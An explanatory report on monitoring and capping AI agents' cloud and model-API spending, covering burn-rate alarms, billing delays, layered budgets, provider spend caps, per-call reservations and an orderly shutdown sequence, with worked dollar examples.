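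Some monitoring systems offer a simpler setting that delays the alarm until the rate has been high for a set time, such as an hour. Google advises against this because a severe fault then takes as long to trigger the alarm as a mild one. An agent spending $250 an hour would spend $250 before the alarm went off. Any brief dip in the rate also restarts the wait, so an agent that alternates between expensive calls and slow tests might never trigger the alarm.

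### What changes when the budget is money

A healthy agent uses most of its budget, whereas a reliable service may use little of its error allowance. The $85-a-day agent has a normal burn rate of 0.85, so Google's slowest alarm, set at a multiple of 1, leaves very little room for ordinary variation. The operator could raise that multiple to 1.5, so that the alarm goes off at $450 in three days. It would then miss the fault that costs $130 a day, but the forecast alarm would catch it.

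Error rates also have an upper limit that spending lacks. A service can't fail more than 100 per cent of its requests, so with a 99.9 per cent target its burn rate can't exceed 1,000. The stolen Google key described earlier cost its owner $10,000 in 30 minutes, a pace that would use up a $3,000 budget in nine minutes. Google points out that a service with a 99.999 per cent target could use its whole monthly error allowance in 26 seconds, before many monitors had collected the data. An alarm can't protect an allowance that small, or a spending budget that is used up very quickly.

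Small budgets cause false alarms. In a service that receives ten requests an hour, one failure is enough to set off Google's fastest alarm. The same rule would page someone when an agent with a $30 monthly budget spent 60 cents in an hour, which is less than the median session cost in the study by Zhu and colleagues. The alarm can instead require spending to exceed a minimum dollar amount as well as a multiple of the budgeted rate. For quiet services, Google also suggests monitoring several services together, although a fault in one of them may then be too small to notice.

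### The $3,000 budget on delayed and live data

Suppose the agent with the $3,000 budget starts spending $250 an hour at the beginning of the month. The budgeted rate is $3,000 / 720, or $4.17 an hour, so the burn rate is 60. The agent reaches 50 per cent of the budget after six hours.

Google Cloud's *Budget API overview* says that calculating actual spending for an alert typically takes up to 24 hours. With that delay, the 50 per cent alarm arrives at hour 30, when the agent has spent $7,500. The table compares this alarm with others, with and without the delay.

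| Alarm | Arrives with live data | Spent by then | Arrives with a 24-hour delay | Spent by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 times the budgeted rate over one hour | 14 minutes | $60 | 24 hours 14 minutes | $6,060 |
| 50% of budget | 6 hours | $1,500 | 30 hours | $7,500 |
| 80% of budget | 9 hours 36 minutes | $2,400 | 33 hours 36 minutes | $8,400 |
| 100% of budget | 12 hours | $3,000 | 36 hours | $9,000 |

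The burn-rate alarm fires so early because the agent spends $60, the limit for a full hour, in only 14.4 minutes. Moving from a 50 per cent alarm on delayed data to a burn-rate alarm on live data saves $7,440, of which $6,000 comes from the live data and $1,440 from the better threshold.

The three delayed alarms on the total arrive within six hours of one another. AWS typically updates its budgets every 8 to 12 hours, so a customer could receive all three alarms in the same update and get no more warning than from a single threshold.

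Live data can come from the token counts and audit log described earlier. The FinOps Foundation's *Managing AI Token Costs from Direct Model Provider APIs* recommends watching tokens per minute for each application as well as daily spending.

For a few services, Google's spend caps provide faster alarms than those on total spending. Google Cloud sends emails at 50, 80 and 100 per cent of the cap, based on early cost estimates, before it blocks further use. The customer can't change these levels, and each cap covers only one service in one project.

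### Limits for runs, agents, teams and accounts

An alarm on the whole account may fire too late to catch a fault in one small agent, so operators often set limits at several levels. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends limits per cycle, per task and per day. The cycle limit catches a runaway loop, the task limit catches a single request that causes too much work, and the daily limit catches a lasting rise in spending. A company can also set limits for each run, agent, team and account.

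A limit at one level doesn't guarantee the level above it. If each run may cost at most $5 and the agent starts 1,000 runs, it can spend $5,000 without breaking the rule. The same happens with agents in an account. For n agents with limits L₁ to Lₙ, the account is certain to stay within its budget only if

L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ ≤ B.

Suppose ten agents share the $3,000 budget and each normally spends $250 a month. Limits of $300 would satisfy the formula but leave each agent little room for a busy month, so the operator sets them at $450, assuming the agents won't all be busy at once. Then someone switches all ten to a more expensive model, which raises their costs by 40 per cent. Each agent now spends $350, or 78 per cent of its limit. None sets off an 80 per cent alarm, even though together they spend $3,500, which is $500 over budget.

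The assumption failed because the agents' costs rose for a shared reason. A change of model, a price rise or a surge in customers can raise every agent's costs at once, and only an alarm on total spending will detect the increase.

Providers' own limits can add up in the same way. Anthropic lets customers divide an organisation into workspaces, each with its own monthly spend limit. Anthropic says a workspace's limit must be lower than the organisation's, but the workspaces' limits can still add up to more than that. If five workspaces each have a limit of $900 and the organisation's limit is $1,000, a faulty agent in one workspace could leave the other four with $100 between them.

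Customers can also mistake a per-person limit for a limit on total spending. Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise Admin API reference guide* describes an organisation-wide default that applies separately to each member who has no limit of their own and none for their group or seat type. With a default of $100, 50 such members could together spend $5,000 unless another limit covers the whole organisation.

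Alarms at the lower levels are still needed to trace a rise in spending to its source, and the FinOps Foundation recommends alerts for each application or team as well as for the account.

### Setting the levels from past runs

The FinOps Foundation suggests measuring an application's spending for 30 to 60 days, then setting the budget at, for example, 110 to 120 per cent of that baseline, with alerts at 80 and 100 per cent. With these numbers, a normal month ends at between 83 and 91 per cent of the budget, so the 80 per cent alert fires every normal month, between day 27 and day 29. The alert is informative only if the recipient checks the date, since on day 10 it would be a clear warning. An alternative is to compare the total with what the agent has usually spent by that day of the month.

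*Auto-adjusting AWS Budget Alerts*, from London's Hackney Council, describes a program that instead resets the alert threshold on the first of each month to the average spending of the past three months. If spending varies evenly around a steady average, the alert will fire in about half of all healthy months. The threshold also rises after a month of overspending. Two months at $3,000 followed by one at $9,000 would raise it to $5,000, so spending $2,000 more than the usual $3,000 in the next month would not trigger an alert.

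A better way to choose a threshold is to replay past spending, as in the test of statistical detectors, and count the false alarms. If the busiest healthy hour cost $80, the standard page at $60 an hour is too sensitive. Raising the multiple from 14.4 to 24 raises the threshold to $100 an hour. For the $250-an-hour fault, the alarm then fires after 24 minutes instead of 14, which costs an extra $40.

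Google recommends using the same windows and multiples for every service. It strongly advises against choosing them separately for each one, because the settings soon become too numerous to manage. Burn-rate multiples scale with the budget, so a company could use the same ones for all but its smallest agents.

### Who receives each alarm

The next table assigns each level one recipient and one action.

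| Level | Alarm | Recipient | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | More than twice the typical cost | A list that the agent's owner reviews weekly | Log |
| Agent | Forecast above the agent's monthly budget | The agent's owner, by ticket | Notify the owner |
| Team | 80% of the team's budget before day 20 | The manager responsible for the budget | Require approval for new runs |
| Account | 14.4 times the budgeted rate over one hour and five minutes | The engineer on call, by phone | Stop the agent responsible |

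Each level may need a stronger action if the fault gets worse. For example, a run could stop automatically when it reaches five times its typical cost. A mistaken stop interrupts only one task at the run level but can halt every agent at the account level. Automatic stops therefore make more sense at the lower levels, while a person should usually decide whether to shut down an account.

Teams can also require approval before any alarm goes off. AWS recommends a cost review before a team upgrades an agent's model or gives it expensive tools. In the example of the ten agents, a review would have revealed the 40 per cent rise before the switch.

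The people who receive a provider's alerts may not be familiar with the agent. By default, Google Cloud emails the billing account's administrators and users, though customers can add others or send the alert to a program that forwards it. AWS allows five alerts per budget, each sent to up to ten email addresses. With that many recipients, each may assume that someone else is dealing with the problem, so the alert should name the person responsible.

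The FinOps Foundation's *Anomaly Management Playbook* sets out a fuller process, in which project managers lead the response, engineers find and fix the cause, and the finance department learns the cost and whether the fix worked. Teams agree on response deadlines and escalate alerts that aren't handled in time. The playbook also advises confirming that an anomaly is real before it reaches an engineer. Checking first is sensible for a forgotten machine that costs $48 a day, but if an agent is spending $250 an hour, two hours of checking would cost $500. When an agent is spending that quickly, it is better to pause it first and investigate afterwards.

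### Evidence on alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to miss or ignore important alerts because there are too many unimportant ones. In an extreme example from Google, an alarm that fires whenever the error rate over ten minutes exceeds the target could go off 144 times a day while the service still meets its monthly goal. If the $85-a-day agent did all its work in eight hours, it would spend at about two and a half times the budgeted rate during those hours and set off a similar spending alarm 48 times a day.

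Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *AlertGuardian*, collected nine days of alert data from more than 200 systems at a large Internet company. Over 70 per cent of the systems produced at least 200 alerts a minute on average. Some produced tens of thousands of alerts a day without a single failure. The causes included duplicate rules, scheduled nightly restarts and thresholds so low that normal variation exceeded them.

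The researchers built software that filtered out about 94 to 95 per cent of the alerts. They also used language models to revise the alert rules, but engineers accepted only 375 of 1,174 revisions, or 32 per cent. An operator should therefore be cautious about letting a model change spending alarms without review.

These were alerts about reliability, and the study counted them without measuring how often staff missed an important one. *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems* (2022) analysed more than 4 million alerts from Huawei Cloud, but these also covered only possible bugs and failures. The studies support the claim that badly chosen thresholds produce huge numbers of useless alerts. It is unknown how far this applies to cost alerts, which are usually much rarer.

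There is even less evidence on how quickly people respond to cost alerts. The FinOps Foundation's playbook lists reaction time and the number of ignored alerts among the figures a team should track, but gives no measurements. The Foundation's method for estimating how much money an alert saved can't show how fast anyone responded either, because the result depends mainly on how often the team would otherwise have checked its spending. An operator can measure response times by sending a few test alarms at unannounced times, including at night, and recording how long people take to answer each one.

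Grouping related alarms reduces the number of messages. On live data, the $250-an-hour fault would set off all four of Google's burn-rate alarms within 72 minutes and the three alarms on the total within 12 hours. Google recommends suppressing the duplicates. The operator should still receive a new message when the fault becomes more serious, for example when spending passes 50 per cent of the budget.

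Planned work also causes false alarms. The playbook advises arranging load tests with the team in advance and agreeing when spending should return to normal. If the operator silences an alarm for a test, it should turn back on automatically at the agreed time, or it may still be silenced when a real fault starts.

### Nights and unanswered alarms

If the $250-an-hour fault starts at night and the engineer reads the alert eight hours after it arrives, the agent will have spent $2,060, including $60 before the alarm.

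Weekends require more care with spending alarms than with error alarms. Google suggests that some teams may prefer to replace the six-hour page with a ticket, depending on who is on call at weekends and on holidays. With a $3,000 monthly budget, that alarm covers faults that spend $25 to $60 an hour, too slowly to trigger the one-hour alarm. If a ticket waits from six on Friday evening until nine on Monday morning, such a fault costs between $1,575 and $3,780, which could exceed the month's budget.

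An agent that works only during the day can have a stricter limit at night, when its normal spending is close to zero. The limit still needs a minimum dollar amount, so that one small scheduled job doesn't wake anyone. An agent that requests approval at midnight may also have to wait until morning while its rented machines keep costing money.

For urgent alarms, the operator can decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. Suppose the system calls the agent's owner first, then a second person after ten minutes, and a program stops the agent after another ten. The $250-an-hour fault then costs about $143 instead of $2,060.

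The program will sometimes stop a healthy agent. If a share q of these alarms is real and a mistaken stop costs C dollars in lost work, automatic stopping pays when

q · $1,917 > (1 − q) · C.

Stopping the agent automatically saves money even if only one alarm in 20 is real, as long as a mistaken stop costs less than about $100. The lost work may be worth much less than that for an agent that sorts documents overnight, but far more for one that takes customers' orders. In the second case, the operator would do better to pay someone to be on call.

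## Stopping the spending: caps, reservations and shutdown

A program that stops an agent when nobody answers an alarm needs a way to cut off the agent's spending. The three main ways to do this act at different moments.

| Method | When it acts | Possible spending beyond the limit | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's cap | After the provider has measured the use | Whatever the agent spends before the block takes effect | Services the cap does not cover |
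| Check before each call | Before the agent spends the money | None, if the cost estimate is high enough | Calls that bypass the check |
| Permissions | Before the agent acts | No dollar limit | Many cheap actions that add up |

### Google's spend caps

Google Cloud's cap blocks one service in one project for the rest of the calendar month. Nambi announced it as a public preview on 28 July 2026. It covers the same services as Google's early anomaly alerts, including the Gemini API and Cloud Run, but not ordinary rented machines.

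Google Cloud enforces the cap using its list-price estimates, so a customer with a 30 per cent discount who sets the cap at $1,000 loses the service after spending $700. To spend the full $1,000, they would have to set the cap at about $1,430.

According to Nambi, caps on AI services take effect within minutes, but the announcement gives no exact figure. Google Cloud warns that enforcement is not instantaneous, bills the customer for any overshoot and suggests setting the cap slightly below the true limit. As with exposure, the necessary margin is about the burn rate times the enforcement delay, plus the cost of requests in progress.

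Assuming a ten-minute delay, an agent that spends $250 an hour overshoots by about $42. The stolen key that cost its owner $10,000 in 30 minutes would have overshot by about $3,300, so a margin large enough for an ordinary fault can be far too small for a theft.

When the cap takes effect, Google pauses new use of the service but completes requests already in progress. It deletes nothing. Machines, storage and other persistent resources stay active and keep costing money. Fixed commitment fees also continue.

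A customer can lift the cap with one click, although the service may take up to an hour to recover fully. The cap won't trigger again that month unless the customer also raises its amount. Suppose a $1,000 cap stops the $250-an-hour agent on the tenth, and a manager lifts the cap without fixing the fault. The agent could then spend $6,000 a day until the end of the month. Google doesn't allow changes to a cap while it is blocking use, so the manager has to lift the cap first and raise it immediately afterwards.

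Google also lifts every cap automatically at the start of the next month. A faulty agent that lost access on the 30th could resume spending on the 1st, so the operator has to switch off the agent as well. Moving a project to another billing account also lifts the block and deletes the project's caps.

### Controls from OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS

Customers can't assume that a provider's limit will always block spending. In May 2024, Willison welcomed a monthly cap on OpenAI projects because the settings page said OpenAI would reject requests beyond it. In a later thread on OpenAI's forum, *Project limits not being respected*, a user wrote that OpenAI had disabled the hard limit, possibly because usage data was delayed. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists hard limits as a new feature on 22 July.

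OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that a spend alert only sends a notification, while a hard limit makes further requests fail. Customers can set a hard limit for a project, the whole organisation or both, but they have to turn enforcement on. Spending can still slightly exceed the limit before the block takes effect.

The blocked requests return error 429, which OpenAI also uses when a customer sends requests too quickly. Waiting and retrying makes sense in that case, but not when the budget has run out. An agent that treats both cases alike could keep retrying for days while its rented machines run up charges. OpenAI includes a separate code for each kind of spend limit, so the agent's program can check for these codes and end the run.

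For ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes monthly limits for each user and a separate cap for the whole workspace. Reaching either one blocks further use, but a task may finish slightly over a user's limit because OpenAI can't always determine its cost until it ends. Usage alerts send notifications but don't block use. A group set to "No limit" inherits the workspace's default, while a workspace set to "No limit" has no cap on spending beyond its prepaid credits.

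Anthropic's limits for Claude Enterprise also block spending. *Giving admins more visibility and control over Claude spend* says that users receive warnings at 75 and 95 per cent of their limit. When they reach it, Anthropic pauses their credits until the end of the month. Administrators can now set individual limits and decide on requests for increases through the Spend Limits API. Using the API to limit whole organisations and workspaces is still in early access, according to Anthropic's *Set Spend Limit*. Limits on users and groups don't cap Claude's work in shared Slack channels because Anthropic bills it to the organisation, which has to set a separate limit.

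Anthropic also offers companies a gateway with spend limits for each developer. Before each request, it checks the developer's spending and blocks the request if they are over a daily, weekly or monthly cap. It adds the request's cost only after the response, so one large request or several simultaneous ones can take the total past the cap. If the gateway's database fails, requests go through by default. In a three-hour outage, an agent spending $250 an hour could spend $750 without the gateway counting it. Companies can block requests during an outage instead, but this also stops agents that are working normally.

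Baker (2026) reports in *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* that AWS added cost controls to Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents, on 6 August. Baker describes them as limits on a single session or run but doesn't explain what happens to calls in progress. The article is weak evidence for the details because it comes from a company that sells software-management tools and dates Google's caps about a month later than Google's own announcement.

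Budget actions, an older AWS feature, can automatically apply a policy that denies further use. But according to InfoQ, they rely on delayed billing data, so a burst of theft can continue for hours before the policy takes effect. The per-cycle and per-task limits that AWS recommends for agents therefore need faster data, such as token counts from a gateway.

In the table, the dates for ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude Enterprise and AgentCore come from Baker.

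| Control | Added in 2026 | What it limits | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise usage limits | 18 June | Each user's monthly use | Blocks |
| Claude Enterprise limits set by API | 2 July | Each user's spending | Blocks |
| OpenAI API hard limit | 22 July | A project or organisation, monthly | Blocks |
| Google spend cap | 28 July | One service in a project, monthly | Blocks new requests |
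| AWS AgentCore cost controls | 6 August | One session or run | Blocks, according to Baker |
| AWS budget actions | Older feature | Spending covered by a budget | Can block, but on delayed data |
| OpenAI and AWS budget alerts | Older feature | Nothing | Only notify |

### Reserving money before each call

To stop overspending in advance, a program has to count money that calls in progress may still spend. Reservation does this in four steps:

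1. Estimate the most the call could cost, using the length of the prompt and a limit on the length of the answer.
2. Set that amount aside, or refuse the call if the remaining budget can't cover it.
3. Make the call with the same limit on the answer.
4. Settle the call by recording its actual cost and returning the rest of the reservation to the budget.

If S is the cost of settled calls, R the total reserved for calls in progress and m the maximum cost of a new call, the program allows the new call only if

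S + R + m ≤ B,

where B is the budget.

Suppose an agent sends 50,000 input tokens to Opus 5.5 and allows up to 4,000 tokens of output. The cached history may no longer be available, so the program uses the cache-write price to calculate the input cost. It reserves $0.33, made up of $0.25 for input and $0.08 for output. If 48,000 input tokens then come from the cache and the answer has only 500 tokens, the call costs about 3 cents and the other 30 cents return to the budget.

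The same method could cover a rented machine, but only if something removes the machine at a set time. Otherwise its cost has no maximum, and no reservation is large enough. A machine that costs $2 an hour and is removed after three hours needs a reservation of $6.

### Ten sub-agents with five dollars left

Checking the balance before each call can fail because of the race described earlier, in which several agents check a shared balance before any of them records its spending. If ten sub-agents all see $5 left and each makes a $1 call, together they spend $10.

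Programmers can fix this with a lock, which combines the check and the reservation into one step that only one agent can perform at a time. The first five agents can then reserve $1 each, which leaves no money for the other five to start. The program holds the lock only while it updates the balance, so the five calls can still run simultaneously.

Khan tested this with three sub-agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, and the program estimated 31. Khan ran each version 30 times. Some versions were written in Rust, a programming language that can prevent two parts of a program from using the same budget. The amounts in the table are in thousandths of a cent.

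| Version | Budget | Calls allowed | Spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python without a lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust with the budget split three ways | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust with a larger budget split three ways | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The properly locked Python counter kept to the budget as well as Khan's Rust software, and for a single agent, even a four-line Python counter did. Rust's advantage is that its compiler rejects the faulty version, so the result doesn't depend on a programmer remembering the lock.

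These tests show how the fault works but don't measure how often it occurs, because Khan turned off the model's randomness and the 30 runs were nearly identical. Under the smaller Rust budget, the system stayed within its limit by refusing every call, so staying within budget is not enough to make a system useful. A better test of reliability used 160 runs with different levels of randomness and found no overspending or mistaken refusals.

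Khan also compared reservation with five other controls on a retry loop with a two-cent budget. Three limited the number of rounds or turns, and two counted dollars after each call. All five went over budget in all 30 runs, while reservation never did. For a single agent, a check after each call allows only one call too many, which may be acceptable if calls cost a few cents. A limit on rounds is riskier because it doesn't account for the cost of each round.

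### When the estimate is too high or too low

Khan's default method reserves four to six times what calls actually cost. This doesn't increase the bill, but it can make the program refuse calls that the budget could cover. If the ten sub-agents had $5 available between them and each $1 call needed a $4 reservation, only one call could start at first. A second could start once the first had settled and left $4, but the $3 left after the second would be too little for a third. If each call needed a $6 reservation, none could start.

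The problem is greatest for small budgets. In a live test with a five-cent budget, Khan's program completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18 after spending 4.04 cents. It couldn't use the remaining 0.96 cents because the average reservation was slightly larger. With a $50 budget, one unused cent would hardly matter, but hundreds of simultaneous reservations could still tie up a lot of money.

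Better estimates reduce the waste. Adjusting the estimate from earlier calls lowered the median reservation from 2.51 to 2.11 times the actual cost. Counting tokens with the model's own tokenizer brought the median close to the actual cost but added roughly 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call, or one and a half to three minutes over a run of 100 rounds.

Estimates can also be too low, especially for reasoning models. These models generate text while working towards an answer, and providers bill for it even if the customer can't see it. Khan says this hidden text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer and that the ordinary output limit doesn't restrict it. If a 500-token answer from Opus 5.5 required another 25,000 hidden tokens, its output would cost 51 cents instead of 1 cent, which is more than the 33 cents reserved in the earlier example.

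Khan recommends using the provider's own limit on reasoning tokens as the main control and including that limit in each reservation. Operators should check which limit covers reasoning tokens for each model, because a reservation can't guarantee a maximum spend without one.

Settlement also depends on the provider reporting usage correctly. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions in which the provider reported only half the actual cost, and 666 went over budget. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session went over, by an average of 138 per cent. Correcting the records against the true bill after every three calls cut the average overshoot to 23 per cent, but real billing data usually arrive too late for such frequent corrections.

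### Calls with an unclear outcome

If the connection fails after the program sends a call, the program may be unable to determine whether the provider processed the call. Returning the reserved money to the budget could leave a real charge uncounted, and repeating the call could mean paying twice.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software for running agents that releases a call's whole reservation if it can establish that the call never started. If the call may have started and there is no reliable record of what it used, the software charges the maximum. It does not treat a time-out or crash as evidence that nothing happened, and it does not automatically repeat the call after a restart.

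Suppose ten calls with 33-cent reservations time out. Charging the maximum takes $3.30 from the remaining budget, even if the calls cost 30 cents. Releasing the reservations would leave the budget intact but could leave up to $3.30 of spending uncounted. Charging the maximum is safer for a strict limit, although an unreliable connection could then stop an agent that is working properly.

Zhang's software also counts each agent's usage against its own limit and that of every agent above it, so a parent's limit covers all its sub-agents. It measures usage in calls and tokens instead of dollars, so an operator would have to add prices. Zhang's tests do not measure how much money the method saves.

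### Permissions that limit the damage

Permissions can prevent some purchases without any spending data or cost estimates. InfoQ recommends policies that prevent an agent's account from renting large machines. A policy like this would have blocked the DN42 agent's request for machines with 48 processors.

A limit on size also needs a limit on number:

maximum hourly cost = number of machines allowed × highest hourly price allowed.

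An agent limited to five machines at up to 10 cents an hour each can spend at most 50 cents an hour on them, or $360 in a 30-day month. Disks and network traffic cost extra.

Operators can restrict which models a key can use in a similar way. The agency that lost $14,000 in a day to a stolen key could have limited that key to Haiku. The attackers could still have used Haiku, so InfoQ's claim that better permissions would have blocked both this theft and the DN42 overrun is too strong for the theft. If the same calls had cost a fortieth as much, the agency would have lost $350, still more than 20 times its usual monthly bill.

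InfoQ also recommends temporary credentials. A key that expires after an hour limits how long a thief can use it, but not how much they can spend in that hour. Likewise, a policy that blocks new machines doesn't remove existing ones.

Khan recommends both a provider's cap for the whole account and separate checks for each agent, because each method has gaps. The provider's cap can also count calls made with a stolen key, but it may take effect too late to stop one agent from using up the budget all the agents share.

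### What stopping costs

Stopping an agent can waste the work it has already done. In the first section's example, input for 100 rounds with caching cost about $2.98, of which the first 90 rounds accounted for about $2.50. Letting the agent finish from there would cost about 48 cents more, while starting again would cost another $2.98. If the program saves the agent's history and resumes after the cache has expired, finishing would cost about $1.34. Saving progress makes an early stop much cheaper, as long as the saved history doesn't contain the fault.

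Stopping an agent partway through a task can do more harm than wasting tokens. If an agent charges a customer's card but stops before recording the order, it may charge the card again if it restarts from the beginning. The operator should check whether the payment went through before allowing a restart.

A mistaken stop can also interrupt other agents. If a test agent and a shop's ordering assistant share a project, the test agent can reach the project's cap and block both. Suppose the assistant normally brings in $200 an hour, someone lifts the cap after eight hours, and the service takes another hour to recover. The shop could lose $1,800 in sales. Giving each agent its own project and limit would confine the stop to the test agent.

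Blocking an agent's model calls can also prevent it from cleaning up. If the agent was going to remove its $55.04-an-hour machine at the end of the task, blocking it first leaves that machine running. A separate program therefore needs permission to find and remove the agent's machines when the agent is blocked.

### An orderly shutdown

For most faults, an operator can use the following sequence:

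1. Stop giving the agent new tasks and turn off anything that would restart it automatically.
2. Block new model calls and purchases, but keep the clean-up program's permission to delete resources.
3. Give calls in progress a short deadline to finish. Save the agent's history, logs and any unfinished work.
4. Stop the agent and all its sub-agents.
5. Check every Region for machines, disks, reserved addresses and services that relaunch machines. Turn off the relaunching services first, then remove what the agent created, keeping any data the operator needs.
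6. Settle the remaining reservations, charging the maximum where the outcome is unclear, and compare the records with the bill when it arrives.

Giving calls in progress five minutes to finish costs about $21 at $250 an hour, but would cost about $1,670 at the rate of the $10,000 theft. An operator who suspects a stolen key should therefore disable it immediately and save the agent's work afterwards.

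The operator should then check the list of running machines and the audit log to confirm that spending has stopped. Practising the sequence on a cheap test machine would reveal missing permissions before a real fault occurs.

### Who may lift a cap

When a spend cap takes effect, Google emails billing administrators and project owners. Lifting a cap requires the same permission as configuring one, which the agent should not hold. An operator can give this permission to a small group and require them to confirm that the fault is fixed before lifting a cap. Anyone who lifts the cap should raise its amount only by what the remaining work needs, so that it can trigger again.

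In ChatGPT Enterprise, owners and administrators can approve higher limits for users, and group managers with permission can do so for their own groups. An increase can be permanent or last until the end of the current usage period. A temporary increase is safer for a single expensive job because nobody has to remember to reverse it. Raising a user's limit doesn't raise the workspace's cap.

For Claude Enterprise, the Primary Owner must create the key that programs use to change spending limits, according to Anthropic. Companies can automate the review of requests for increases, but a script that approves every request would make the limit little more than a warning. Anthropic's gateway records the old and new limits for each change and the person or key responsible, so a company can trace the increases if one agent's limit keeps rising.
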